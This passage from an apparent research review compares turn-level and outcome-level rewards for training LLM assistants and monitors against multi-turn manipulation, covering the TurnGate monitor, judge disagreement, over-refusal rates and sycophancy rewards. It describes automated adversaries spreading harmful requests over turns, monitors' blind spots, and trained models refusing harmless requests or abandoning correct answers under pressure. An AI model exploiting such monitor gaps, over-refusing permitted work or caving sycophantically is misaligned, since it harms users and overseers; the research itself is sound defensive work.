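which lies between the mean and the maximum of the final scores. It does the work of sampled continuations without sampling any. However, *R* is the reward model's own score and not the true outcome, so the running total inherits whatever errors *R* contains.

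PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) uses this idea during reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the procedure. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers. PRIME drops problems where the solutions are all right or all wrong, then updates the reward model on the program's verdicts for the rest. The reward model therefore keeps learning from the current model's solutions without extra labels.

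In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, reward models of this kind were better than their version of Math-Shepherd at choosing among finished solutions, and adding step labels to the training did not improve them further. They seem much weaker at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two PRMs that Cui and colleagues had trained this way. Both had an average F1 of about 31, and even on GSM8K both accepted fewer than half of the fully correct solutions.

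The method would use 10,000 verdicts to score all 40,000 replies in the 10,000 conversations. But the scores could reflect only differences between conversations that end well and those that end badly. Needless early refusals would tend to score well if they are more common in conversations that end safely.

### Labels from a model's own probabilities

The unsupervised PRMs of Gadetsky and colleagues need no outcome labels either, because they learn from the plus and minus signs that a general language model would put after each step. The score for a first error at step *j* is

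log *p*₁⁺ + … + log *p*ⱼ₋₁⁺ + log *p*ⱼ⁻,

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. An error at step 3 then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, compared with 0.22 for no error, 0.18 for an error at step 2 and 0.10 for one at step 1.

The researchers score several solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. The joint score could become very high when the labels put every solution's error at the same position, regardless of where the errors really were, so the researchers had to add a correction. Training without human labels took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on human labels of the same solutions.

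The developer loses an outside check, because the labels come from the general model itself and any mistake it consistently overlooks will probably stay in the data. This could be serious for safety, since a model that misses a harmful request spread over several messages would train the PRM to miss such requests too. As a compromise, the developer can pay for human labels only where they help most. Zheng and colleagues describe ActPRM, which consults human annotators only when the automatic signals are uncertain.

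### Free outcome labels for safety

A developer who generates safety conversations can know in advance what the user is after, even though there are no correct answers to check against. Ma and colleagues built their harmful conversations from a public list of harmful requests and took the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary chats. They matched the two groups in form and length so that these features would not reveal the label. The user's messages follow a script, so one label covers all sixteen rollouts from it.

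This label is enough for the rule that checks the model's stated decision, but a reward for the reply itself still needs a judge. The label can also be wrong if a conversation drifts from its starting request. For example, if a script starts with a harmful request but ends with a harmless one, the rule rewards the model for refusing the harmless request. A developer could catch such cases by checking each script once before training.

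### Labelling the decisive turn automatically

The starting request doesn't show when a conversation becomes harmful. Shen and colleagues labelled this point automatically in the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset, which they used to train the TurnGate monitor. They began with 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, each set split evenly between chemistry and cybersecurity. From each request they generated 20 conversations, which gave them 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless ones.

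In the harmful half, an automated adversary pursued the request over several turns, adapting to the assistant's replies. After each reply, an evaluator tested whether the conversation so far contained enough information for a capable person to achieve the harmful aim (the sufficiency test). The first turn that passed became the decisive turn, and the conversation stopped there. Labelling a conversation is much easier than monitoring one because the evaluator has access to the user's aim, which a monitor in use does not.

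The harmless half started from requests that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones but have legitimate aims. The same program asked questions over several turns until it had a full answer. One conversation is about the sociology of drug trafficking, and three of the monitors compared with TurnGate wrongly blocked it, each at a different turn. Without such conversations, a monitor could score well just by reacting to alarming words.

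Several kinds of labelling error are likely:

- The search stops at the first positive result, so an evaluator that is too quick to find the information sufficient puts the decisive turn too early.
- What counts as sufficient depends on what the user already knows. An expert may reach the decisive turn before a novice would.
- All harmless conversations count as safe throughout because of their aim. If one happens to reveal the same information as a harmful conversation, the two get opposite labels, and a monitor that can't see the aim has no way to get both right.

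To reduce errors in the harmful half, Shen and colleagues had a second model confirm that the information was sufficient at the decisive turn and insufficient one turn earlier. This should catch many mistakes in timing, but two language models can be wrong in the same way about what is dangerous. The researchers call the labels empirical estimates that depend partly on the choice of judge.

The 16,000 conversations also come from only 800 requests, with 20 conversations per request, which limits their variety. The researchers kept all conversations from one request in the same part of the data so that a monitor could not score well by memorizing requests from training. The test set covers 120 requests, half of them harmful.

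### How far judges disagree

Ma and colleagues compared seven sources of verdicts on the final turns of 3,738 manipulative test conversations. Six were judges that saw only what the user would see, and the seventh was the trained model's own stated decision to comply or refuse. Verdicts from every pair of sources were positively but only moderately correlated, and the judges disagreed on a substantial share of conversations. The model's stated decision agreed with the judges about as well as they agreed with each other.

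Their results for the untrained Qwen3-8B show how large the differences can be. The table gives the model's safe rate on three of the benchmarks, as scored by each judge.

| Judge | CoSafe | MultiBreak | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.6% | 23.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.9% | 27.1% | 62.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.5% | 27.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.3% | 22.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 93.1% | 26.0% | 42.4% |
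| HarmBench-13B | 71.8% | 22.0% | 52.7% |

On CoSafe, the safe rates from Llama Guard 3 and StrongREJECT differ by 66 percentage points, so the two judges must have given opposite verdicts on at least 66% of the conversations. On MultiBreak, all six judges' safe rates are within about five points of each other, although judges with equal rates can still disagree about which conversations were safe. The judges' order of strictness also changes between datasets. StrongREJECT is the strictest on CoSafe and the second most lenient on AdvBench, so a developer couldn't correct for the differences by adjusting one threshold.

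Disagreement over verdicts matters less when comparing training methods than when training a model. An error that affects all methods alike doesn't change their ranking. On Qwen3-8B, the model trained with the rule-based reward ranked first or second on every benchmark under each of five additional judges. During training, however, every wrong verdict pushes the model in the wrong direction on that conversation.

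### Errors over many turns

Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of replies, independently each time. It judges the ending correctly in 90% of conversations, but labels every turn correctly in only 66% of four-turn conversations and 12% of twenty-turn ones. This doesn't by itself make turn labels worse for training, because outcome labels can give just as many replies the wrong score. In 10,000 four-turn conversations, the judge gets about 4,000 turn labels wrong. It gets only about 1,000 endings wrong, but if the developer applies each verdict to all four replies, about 4,000 replies get the wrong score.

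False flags are a larger problem, because most replies in a harmful conversation are harmless and false flags can outnumber correct ones. Suppose half of the 10,000 conversations have a decisive turn, always at the last reply, and the judge flags 90% of decisive turns and 5% of all other replies. Judging only the last replies produces 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, so about 5% of the flags are wrong. Judging every reply adds 1,500 false flags and raises that share to 28%. If the conversations had twenty turns, it would be 68%. An early false flag also hides the real decisive turn later in the conversation, because by definition only the first flagged reply can count as decisive.

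Real labeling errors are probably not independent. A judge that is wrong about a topic is likely to be wrong about it at every turn. The errors therefore cluster in fewer conversations, but relabeling with the same judge won't remove them.

Random errors do less harm to values estimated from continuations, because they partly average out. Suppose one reply leads to a safe ending 70% of the time and another 50% of the time. A judge that mislabels 10% of endings at random would put these rates at 66% and 50%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the first reply still scores higher. Consistent errors don't average out, so if the judge always marks a certain kind of evasive but harmful ending as safe, every earlier reply that makes such an ending more likely gets too high a value.

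## Safety-training experiments that compare the two

Turn labels cost more than outcome labels, so developers who pay for them want a safer model or fewer needless refusals. Safety experiments give only limited evidence on whether they get either. Ma and colleagues found that an assistant trained with a reward for its final reply was safer than one trained with that reward spread over all its replies. Shen and colleagues trained a monitor, and their best version learned from turn-level rewards. The turn-level scores in the two experiments contained very different information, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. Shen and colleagues also compared turn labels with conversation labels in supervised training, but neither experiment made that comparison for reinforcement learning.

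### An assistant trained on its final reply

Ma and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, on an equal mix of harmless conversations and five kinds of scripted manipulation. Conversations had up to seven turns, and GRPO trained the models on only the last one. The reward came either from the rule that checks the model's written decision or from a classifier, HarmBench-13B, acting as a judge. GPT-5 mini scored the tests, so a model could not do well simply by satisfying the judge used in its training.

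The researchers also trained both models with other methods on the same conversations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies, making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. *MTSA* scores such pairs by how the conversation later ends, and MUSE-D builds them with a published set of risk rules. In the table, the safe rate is an average over five benchmarks, and the last two columns show refusals of harmless requests on an easier test (XSTest) and a harder one (XSB).

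| Model and training | Safe rate | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, instructions only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama, final reply, rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama, final reply, judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama, DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% | 34.4% |
| Llama, *MTSA* | 69.2% | 10.8% | 36.5% |
| Llama, MUSE-D | 67.2% | 8.4% | 33.2% |
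| Qwen, untrained | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, instructions only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen, final reply, rule | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen, final reply, judge | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen, DPO | 80.2% | 26.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen, *MTSA* | 84.8% | 38.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen, MUSE-D | 85.7% | 20.4% | 40.9% |

The rows marked "instructions only" show untrained models given the rule version's instructions. On Llama, these instructions account for about a fifth of the rule version's gain in safe rate. On Qwen, they account for more than half of the gain, 25.7 of the 47.3 points between 46.1% and 93.4%, so the reward does not explain the whole rise.

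Every version trained on the final reply refused more harmless requests than the untrained model. Qwen trained with the rule refused more than half of the requests in the harder test, up from 15.6% before training. This increase is too large to be explained by chance, since the 95% confidence intervals on these tests are about ±5 percentage points.

The safe rate was higher with the judge on Llama and with the rule on Qwen. Ma and colleagues do not establish why. The two versions also gave the model different options, since only the judge version let it redirect the user. These results therefore give developers no general reason to prefer either reward.

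Training on the final reply beat the preference methods by a wide margin on Llama and by a smaller one on Qwen. On Qwen, the judge version's average was 1.9 points above MUSE-D's, and Ma and colleagues consider the two comparable. The rule version was 7.7 points above MUSE-D, but it also refused more harmless requests on both tests, so some of its extra safety may come from being stricter in general.

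The rows for DPO and *MTSA* come closer to testing credit assignment, because *MTSA* credits a reply in the middle of a conversation for what happens later. On Llama, this made no difference to the safe rate. On Qwen, it raised the safe rate by 4.6 points, but refusals on XSTest also rose, from 26.0% to 38.4%, which is hardly a better balance. The two methods also used different pairs of replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crediting replies for later outcomes.

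Tuning may matter more than any of these differences. At first, DPO, *MTSA* and MUSE-D left Qwen about where it started. *MTSA* had little effect because Ma and colleagues had normalized the difference between the two endings, which the original method does not do. The target was then a shift of about one unit in log-probability, which multiplies the better reply's probability relative to the worse one's by only about 2.7. The model reached this target without changing its behaviour. Without the normalization, the target was near 350 units and the safe rate rose by nearly 40 points to 84.8%. By comparison, only 8.6 points separate *MTSA* from the rule version. On Llama, the researchers kept the published settings, so the low figures there may understate what the preference methods can do.

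Preference methods also differ from GRPO in ways other than the reward. They learn from stored pairs, and these versions had no separate decision for the training to act on. A direct comparison would have to change only how reward is assigned to turns.

### Spreading the final score over every turn

Ma and colleagues came closer to this in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method and keeps the rest. They spread the outcome reward across the individual turns instead of applying it only to the last. Safety fell, and over-refusal was the lowest of the versions they compared.

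This result comes from one model, Llama, and Ma and colleagues present it as bars in a chart. More importantly, no turn received its own label. Each turn received either the full final score or an equal share of it, and these two schemes are equivalent here. Because the user follows a script, all rollouts in a group have the same number of turns. Sharing the score therefore divides every reward in the group by the same number, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that out. The ablation shows the effect of a broadcast reward, which updates every reply based on the final outcome. It does not test the effect of judging each turn independently.

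Ma and colleagues had predicted that scoring every turn would work badly because easy turns would dominate. In GRPO, however, easy turns can't dominate merely because there are many of them. Suppose a conversation has six easy turns and a difficult seventh, and a judge gives each reply 1 or 0. If every rollout handles the easy turns correctly, the totals are 6 or 7. Subtracting the group mean removes the six shared points and leaves the same advantages as an outcome-level reward. If the training program compares replies turn by turn instead, the easy turns all get an advantage of zero.

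The easy turns can still add noise if their scores vary. Suppose each easy turn scores 0 in 2% of rollouts, through a bad reply or a mistake by the judge, and the last turn scores 0 in 10%. The variance of the last score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The six easy turns together contribute 6 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.118, if their failures are independent. About 57% of the variance in the totals then comes from turns that nearly always go well. So the explanation is partly convincing when a developer adds up the scores, but much less so when each turn is compared separately.

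Dilution seems a better explanation for the ablation result, because easy turns had no scores of their own that could dominate. Most of the early replies in a scripted conversation probably had little effect on the ending, but they received the same advantage as the last reply and so added noise to the update. If only one turn in seven is critical, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of up to √7, or about 2.6, according to Pernot and Retault's formula. The model would then learn the final decision more slowly. Training on that decision raised both safety and over-refusal, so a model that had learned less of it should have lower values of both, as happened in the ablation.

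A further ablation supports this finding. When the researchers limited the update to the text up to and including the last decision, the model was more robust but refused somewhat more harmless requests than when the update was spread over the conversation.

Ma and colleagues offer a stronger interpretation, that the spread-out reward weakens the safety decision and pushes the model toward indiscriminate compliance. Longer training could distinguish the two explanations. The gap should shrink as the model sees more conversations if the problem is only dilution, but persist or grow if the reward is pushing the model toward compliance.

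Two features of the experiment may explain why over-refusal was low. In the four-turn example, a broadcast reward taught the model to refuse harmless requests because one rollout in the group refused everything. Llama refused few harmless requests before training, so such rollouts were probably rare on innocuous early messages. Half of the training conversations were also harmless, and in those a rollout that ends with a refusal scores zero. Broadcasting that zero penalizes any earlier refusals in the same rollout. Whether a broadcast reward teaches a model to refuse too much or too little therefore depends on the model's initial behavior and the mix of conversations.

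The written decision also mattered more than how the reward was assigned to turns. Removing the decision hurt the results more than any other change in the ablation. Safety fell on every benchmark, and on manipulation written by people the trained model became less safe than the original one. This version kept the reward, the data and the written assessment, so much of the safety gain evidently came from making the model commit to a decision before replying.

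### A monitor trained on labelled turns

The training data for TurnGate, Shen and colleagues' monitor, mark the decisive turn of every harmful conversation, so its turn labels contain information that the ending alone doesn't. The researchers trained four versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

- One learned from labels for whole conversations, with no information about the decisive turn.
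- One learned from plain turn labels, with every turn a separate example marked "pass" or "block".
- One learned from the same turn labels, but each counted in proportion to the size of the reward at that turn.
- TurnGate itself started from the version with weighted labels and continued with reinforcement learning on turn-level rewards.

The main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of two scores. For the first, a monitor gets 1 on a harmful conversation if it blocks at the decisive turn *t*\*, *t*/*t*\* if it blocks earlier at turn *t*, and 0 if it misses the decisive turn. The second is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor passes in full. A monitor therefore can't do well by blocking everything or passing everything.

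| Training | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: blocked at decisive turn | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 0.568 |
| Plain turn labels | 7.0% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% | 0.361 |
| Weighted turn labels | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 0.610 |
| Turn-level reinforcement learning | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 0.699 |

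Shen and colleagues' results contradict their claim that the conversation-level version did worse than the turn-level methods "across the board". The version with plain turn labels had a much lower F1 than the conversation-level version, and it blocked less often at the decisive turn, which the labels are meant to identify. Its F1 was also lower when the researchers gave early blocks no credit (0.278 compared with 0.386). Its only clear advantage was blocking fewer harmless conversations.

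Easy turns probably did dominate here. Each harmful conversation has one turn marked "block", and every other turn in the data is marked "pass". If all conversations had three turns, like the two examples that Shen and colleagues print, only one label in six would be "block", and a monitor that passed everything would match 83% of the labels. This stage used supervised learning to train the monitor to reproduce the labels, so there was no group mean to cancel what the easy turns have in common. The monitor trained on plain labels missed 73.8% of harmful conversations, and weighting the labels roughly halved that figure. Ma and colleagues' worry about easy turns is therefore justified in this setting, but changing the weights addressed much of it while keeping the turn labels.

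The monitor trained on conversation labels made the opposite mistake, blocking too early in 62.9% of harmful conversations. Its labels did not indicate that the opening of a harmful conversation can still be harmless. It also stopped 39.1% of the harmless conversations, which share much of their vocabulary with the harmful ones.

Reinforcement learning then raised F1 from 0.610 to 0.699, and the monitor blocked about as many harmless conversations as before. Misses fell by 20.2 points, while blocks at the decisive turn rose by 7.1 points and early blocks by 13.1, so early blocks account for about two thirds of the drop in misses. The average distance between the block and the decisive turn grew slightly, from 0.90 to 1.02 turns. The final stage seems to have improved the monitor's recognition of harmful conversations more than its timing.

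This last improvement can't be credited to turn-level rewards specifically, because Shen and colleagues did not train any version by reinforcement learning on outcomes alone. Such a version might earn 1 for blocking anywhere in a harmful conversation or for passing a harmless one in full, and 0 otherwise. The gain could come from reinforcement learning itself or from training the monitor for longer. The researchers also used a single random seed, so the results don't show how much F1 would vary across training runs.

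### Why both results can be right

The turn scores in the two experiments contained different information. The ablation by Ma and colleagues copied the score for how the conversation ended to every turn. In TurnGate's data, an evaluator that knew the user's aim had identified the turn at which the conversation became harmful, which a monitor can't recover from the ending of a single conversation. The failure of copied scores is therefore weak evidence against labels based on examining each turn.

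The two models also had different tasks. TurnGate must decide when to intervene, and the right moment varies from one conversation to the next. Ma and colleagues' assistant faced scripts in which manipulation culminates in the last message, so a reward for the final reply was already a reward for the reply at the decisive turn. TurnGate's developers needed an evaluator to find that turn. On this reading, both experiments support concentrating the training on the decisive turn, and they differ in whether a developer needs labels to locate it.

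A real conversation often continues after the decisive turn. If the assistant reveals something dangerous at turn 4 and the user then says thank you, the final reply is harmless and the model learns nothing useful from a reward for it. Ma and colleagues' approach would need to cut the conversation at the right point, which brings back the work of labeling turns.

The cost of acting early matters as well. Ma and colleagues measure whether the final reply is safe, so their safe rate would not penalize an assistant for refusing the harmless opening questions in a harmful conversation. TurnGate's F1 reduces the credit for early blocks. The effect of this choice is visible if every block at or before the decisive turn counts as a full success:

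| Training | Harmful conversations stopped in time | Harmless conversations passed | F1 with full credit for early blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation labels | 91.1% | 60.9% | 0.730 |
| Plain turn labels | 26.2% | 93.0% | 0.409 |
| Weighted turn labels | 62.1% | 84.0% | 0.714 |
| Turn-level reinforcement learning | 82.3% | 83.4% | 0.828 |

Conversation labels now do slightly better than weighted turn labels, and they stop more harmful conversations than TurnGate does. TurnGate still has the best overall balance because it interrupts far fewer harmless users. The case for the complete method therefore holds whether or not early blocking is a real problem, but the case for turn labels in supervised training depends on it being one.

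It is reasonable to argue against penalizing early blocks in harmful conversations, because the person who loses a harmless answer is seeking to do harm, and the false-alarm rate already measures the inconvenience to everyone else. However, no test set covers all the harmless reasons for asking the same opening questions. A monitor that blocks well before anything dangerous has happened is reacting to the topic, and it will probably do the same when a chemistry student raises it. Early blocks therefore deserve more weight when the harmless test conversations represent real users poorly.

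In both experiments, one training method made the model more permissive, though the main conclusions obscure this similarity. Spreading the final score across turns made the assistant less safe and gave it the lowest over-refusal. Plain turn labels made the monitor miss the most harmful conversations and block the fewest harmless ones. The cause was probably noise in the first case and a shortage of "block" labels in the second. In both cases, much of the training covered turns where going along with the user was correct, and the model learned too little about the turn where it wasn't.

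### Turn-level training in other defences

*MTSA* argues that training only on the last round of a conversation generalizes poorly. Its complete method works to some extent. After three rounds of training, the success rate of its simulated manipulator against Zephyr-7B fell from 74.5% to 23.5%. But the main experiments compare safety only with other training algorithms, such as DPO. For last-round training, they report only token use. *MTSA* used 34% fewer training tokens than last-round training, but about 20% more tokens in total when the regenerated conversations are included. (The paper reports an increase of 16.96% because it divides the difference by the larger total.) Whether the extra tokens improve generalization remains untested.

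In *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), adding preference data on risky intermediate turns to data on final turns cut average attack success only from 9.64% to 9.01%. If each of the three multi-turn tests used the same 159 requests, as seems likely from the percentages, the difference is three conversations out of 477.

Independent turn scores appear in work on models that read images as well as text. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, had a large model score the safety and helpfulness of every reply. They addressed the problem of easy turns directly, by giving more weight to turns on which the rollouts disagree. With *v*ₜ as the variance of the safety scores at turn *t* across eight rollouts, and *m*ₜ as their mean, the weight of the turn is

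*α*ₜ = exp(*U*ₜ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ), where *U*ₜ = *v*ₜ exp(−*m*ₜ).

The reward for the rollout is the weighted sum of its turn scores, with helpfulness counting a tenth as much as safety. If the safety scores run from 0 to 1, *U*ₜ can't exceed about 0.16. In a four-turn conversation, the turn whose safety scores vary most across rollouts would then get at most 28% of the weight, compared with 25% under equal weighting, so the weighting would hardly matter. The formula also gives no extra weight to a turn on which all eight rollouts are unsafe, because the variance is zero, as it is when all eight are safe. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless write that the formula handles the all-unsafe case.

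Their complete method lowered the rate of unsafe replies from 48.9% to 28.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a test with eight-turn conversations. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, refusals of harmless requests fell from 17.0% to 12.8% on one test, so turn-level scoring doesn't have to make a model stricter. But the reward was only part of the method. Reinforcement learning alone gave modest improvements, and the model often answered harmful requests even when it recognized the intention behind them. Results improved when the researchers first trained it on about 500 examples, most of them refusals. They tested the method with and without each stage, but didn't try an outcome-level reward in place of the turn scores.

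A developer can also use turn-level rewards without changing the assistant. In *Robust Critics*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) trained critics to choose among a fixed model's replies at each turn.

1. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants.
2. A critic scores each guess, and the program picks one at random, with higher-scoring guesses more likely.
3. The model writes several replies based on that guess.
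4. A second critic scores the replies, and the program picks one in the same way.

The reward at each turn has one point for a safe reply and another for successfully helping a harmless user. The critic for the guesses learns to predict the current reward plus the discounted rewards of later turns, so it can assign a high value to a guess that raises the reward only in later turns.

Belaire and colleagues applied critics built on a 7-billion-parameter model to replies from GPT-5.4-mini. In simulated medical conversations, the assistant successfully refused 75.5% of manipulative users, up from 45.9% without the critics, while the share of harmless users who got what they needed fell from 99.0% to 96.2%. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before answering, without the critics, raised successful refusals only to 50.0%, so extra reasoning doesn't explain the gain. The main comparisons don't include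 a critic trained only on final scores. Such a critic can also learn, by passing the final score back through its own predictions, so the improvement doesn't show that rewards at every turn were necessary.

Shen and colleagues' supervised versions show how turn labels affect a monitor trained to reproduce them. No published safety experiment seems to make the same comparison for reinforcement learning, training one model on independent turn labels and on outcomes alone with everything else equal. Outside safety, the Wikipedia experiment by Wei and colleagues comes close, because two of its versions used the same scores and differed only in how they assigned credit. A safety version could train copies of one assistant with the same number of rollouts and three different rewards: a score for the final reply, that score copied to every turn, and a separate verdict on each reply, compared turn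 by turn. The decisive turn would have to come at different points in different conversations, because if it always came last, a reward for the final reply would already single it out. The simulated user would also have to react to the assistant, so that redirecting the conversation early could improve the outcome.

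## Training a model to keep a correct answer under pressure

Turn labels are easier to produce when a user presses a model to abandon a correct answer than when a user spreads a harmful request over many messages, because a developer can check every reply against the correct answer. In *SPINE*, Tang and colleagues use a judge to score each reply from 4, for explicitly rejecting the user's false belief, to 0, for asserting it. A reply that keeps the general position but makes a soft concession scores 2. The judge reads only the current exchange and the correct position. In a sample of 100 replies, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 about whether the model had collapsed.

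Pressure can change a model's answer over several turns without any single turn being decisive. The model also has to be able to change its answer when the user is right. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence from pressure. A user who explains how the body processes a drug is giving evidence, while a user who tells the model to agree because they are a doctor is applying pressure.

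Even an objection without reasons can be useful. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models on multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens for its reply, the challenge left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens, the model corrected 43% of its wrong answers and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If a share *p* of the first answers is right, and the model abandons a share *c* of those and corrects a share *k* of the others, a challenge raises accuracy when

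*k*/*c* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

If a model is right 80% of the time, changing its answers under pressure improves its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons correct ones. Penalizing every change of answer after an objection that gives no reason would also discourage the model from correcting its mistakes.

### What a score for the ending misses

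Suppose one model gives the correct answer throughout, while another abandons it at turn 2 and returns to it at turn 5. A reward based only on the final answer gives both models full marks, although the second model's user had the wrong answer for three turns.

Reasoning models often recover after switching to a wrong answer. In the tests by Li, Krishnan and Padman, they switched in 1,108 conversations and ended on the correct answer in at least 609 of these (55%).

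The researchers also use a score that gives early answers more weight, the sum of *s*ᵢ*γ*^*i*, where *s*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and *γ* is below 1/2. This score distinguishes the two models above, but it would make a poor training reward because an early correct answer counts for more than all the later ones together. With *γ* = 0.4, a model whose five answers are right, wrong, right, right and right scores 1.25, while a model that answers right, right, wrong, wrong and wrong, and so never recovers, scores 1.40.

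If all the training conversations start from a correct answer and contain only bad arguments, a model that ignores everything the user writes gets full marks at every turn, so scoring every turn doesn't discourage stubbornness. Suppose instead that the model should keep its answer in a share *f* of conversations and change it in the rest. A model that never changes its answer then succeeds in *f* of them, and one that always agrees with the user succeeds in 1 − *f*. With an even mix, each succeeds in 50% of conversations.

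Tests can have the same gap. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that all five base models held out for more turns after GRPO training with a Bayesian Truth Serum reward, which scores a group of answers to the same question against one another. But only one setting of the multi-turn benchmark penalizes a model for giving the same answer whatever the user writes, so some of the improvement could be stubbornness. *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy test, has separate labels for reversing without new reasons and for failing to update when given genuine ones, and describes the second as rare.

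In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) show that testing only whether a model resists suggestions can be misleading. They added a suggested answer to factual questions, and half of the suggestions corrected a mistake by the model. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also used credible information much less.

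### A reward for holding and updating

Let *a*ₜ be the model's answer at turn *t*, and *g*ₜ the answer best supported by everything in the conversation so far. A simple turn-level reward is

*r*ₜ = *w*ₜ if *a*ₜ = *g*ₜ, and −*w*ₜ otherwise.

The weight *w*ₜ is 1 at ordinary turns and *u* at turns where new evidence changes the best-supported answer, *g*ₜ. The model earns points by keeping its answer while *g*ₜ stays the same and updating it when *g*ₜ changes.

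The reward compares each answer with *g*ₜ instead of with the model's previous answer. Otherwise, a model that had wrongly given in would earn points for repeating its mistake and lose points for correcting it.

In the following example, a user asks about tonight's last train, and four models respond differently. Bold marks the answers that match *g*ₜ.

| Turn | User's message | *g*ₜ | A | B | C | D |
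|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pastes the timetable and asks for the last train | 23:10 | **23:10** | **23:10** | **23:10** | **23:10** |
| 2 | Thinks it is 23:40 | 23:10 | **23:10** | **23:10** | 23:40 | 23:40 |
| 3 | Insists on 23:40 | 23:10 | **23:10** | **23:10** | 23:40 | 23:40 |
| 4 | Pastes an official notice that engineering works have moved tonight's last train to 22:50 | 22:50 | **22:50** | 23:10 | **22:50** | **22:50** |
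| 5 | Doubts the notice and insists on 23:40 | 22:50 | **22:50** | 23:10 | **22:50** | 23:40 |
| | Total turn-level reward (*u* = 2) | | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| | Reward for final answer only | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the outcome-level reward, the turn-level reward distinguishes A, which was right throughout, from C, which gave way for two turns. But if the conversation had stopped at turn 3, A and the stubborn model B would have tied under either reward.

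Raising *u* increases the effective penalty for failing to update, but only if the developer adds up the scores across turns. If GRPO instead compares replies turn by turn, and a script supplies the evidence at the same turn in every rollout, all the rewards at that turn are *u* or −*u*. Dividing by their standard deviation cancels *u*. The developer then has to set the balance by choosing how many conversations contain evidence.

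Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the evidence available at the time, since credible evidence can point to a wrong answer. If the notice in the example were out of date, a model that followed it would still have responded sensibly, but a reward based on an answer key would penalize it. Such a reward would also favor a model that accepted an unsupported claim that happened to be true.

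Someone therefore has to judge the evidence as well as the answer. If the user's messages are scripted, the developer can do this in advance. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) built such material from existing datasets by pairing questions with supporting passages or worked solutions. With a simulated user that adapts to the model, a judge would have to decide at every turn whether the latest message contained new evidence, and the simulated user might make up evidence.

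*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) scores changes in correctness in a similar way. Its reward subtracts 2*a* when a right answer becomes wrong, adds 2*a* when a wrong answer becomes right, and gives a small penalty when an answer stays wrong. The paper uses this reward to train a controller that decides which messages debating models exchange, while the models that answer stay unchanged.

### Splitting the reward by kind of failure

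Mohsin and colleagues reward holding an answer and updating it separately. For each of 800 questions, they generated two passages of evidence that support opposite answers and recorded a reply to each passage without any pressure. They kept a question only if a separate language-inference model found that the two replies contradicted each other. They then added a claim by the user at three levels of authority, from a student to a Nobel laureate, which gives six prompts per question. The user always favours the same answer, so one passage supports the user and the other opposes them.

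Let *b* be the reply to the same passage without pressure, *y* the new reply, and *o* the user's claim. *E*(*b*, *y*) is the language-inference model's probability that *b* implies *y*, and *K*(*b*, *y*) is its probability that *b* contradicts *y*. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − *K*(*b*, *y*) |
| Context fidelity | *E*(*b*, *y*) |
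| Position consistency | *E*(*b*, *y*) − *K*(*b*, *y*) if the passage opposes the user, otherwise 0 |
| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | *E*(*o*, *y*), plus 1 if the reply hedges |
| Factual correctness (mathematics and physics only) | *E*(*b*, *y*) |

The factual correctness term has the same formula as context fidelity, and position consistency equals the sum of the first two terms minus 1. The reward therefore combines two comparisons with the unpressured reply and a penalty for agreeing or hedging. The weights depend on the subject and on whether the evidence opposes the user. The agreement penalty also applies when the evidence supports the user, so the other terms must outweigh it for the model to agree when it should.

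The researchers first trained the models to imitate the unpressured replies and then used GRPO with four replies per prompt. They removed one term at a time on Llama 3.1 8B:

- Without pressure resistance, the measured shift between low and high pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15.
- Without context fidelity, the measure of agreement with the unpressured reply fell from 0.18 to 0.09.
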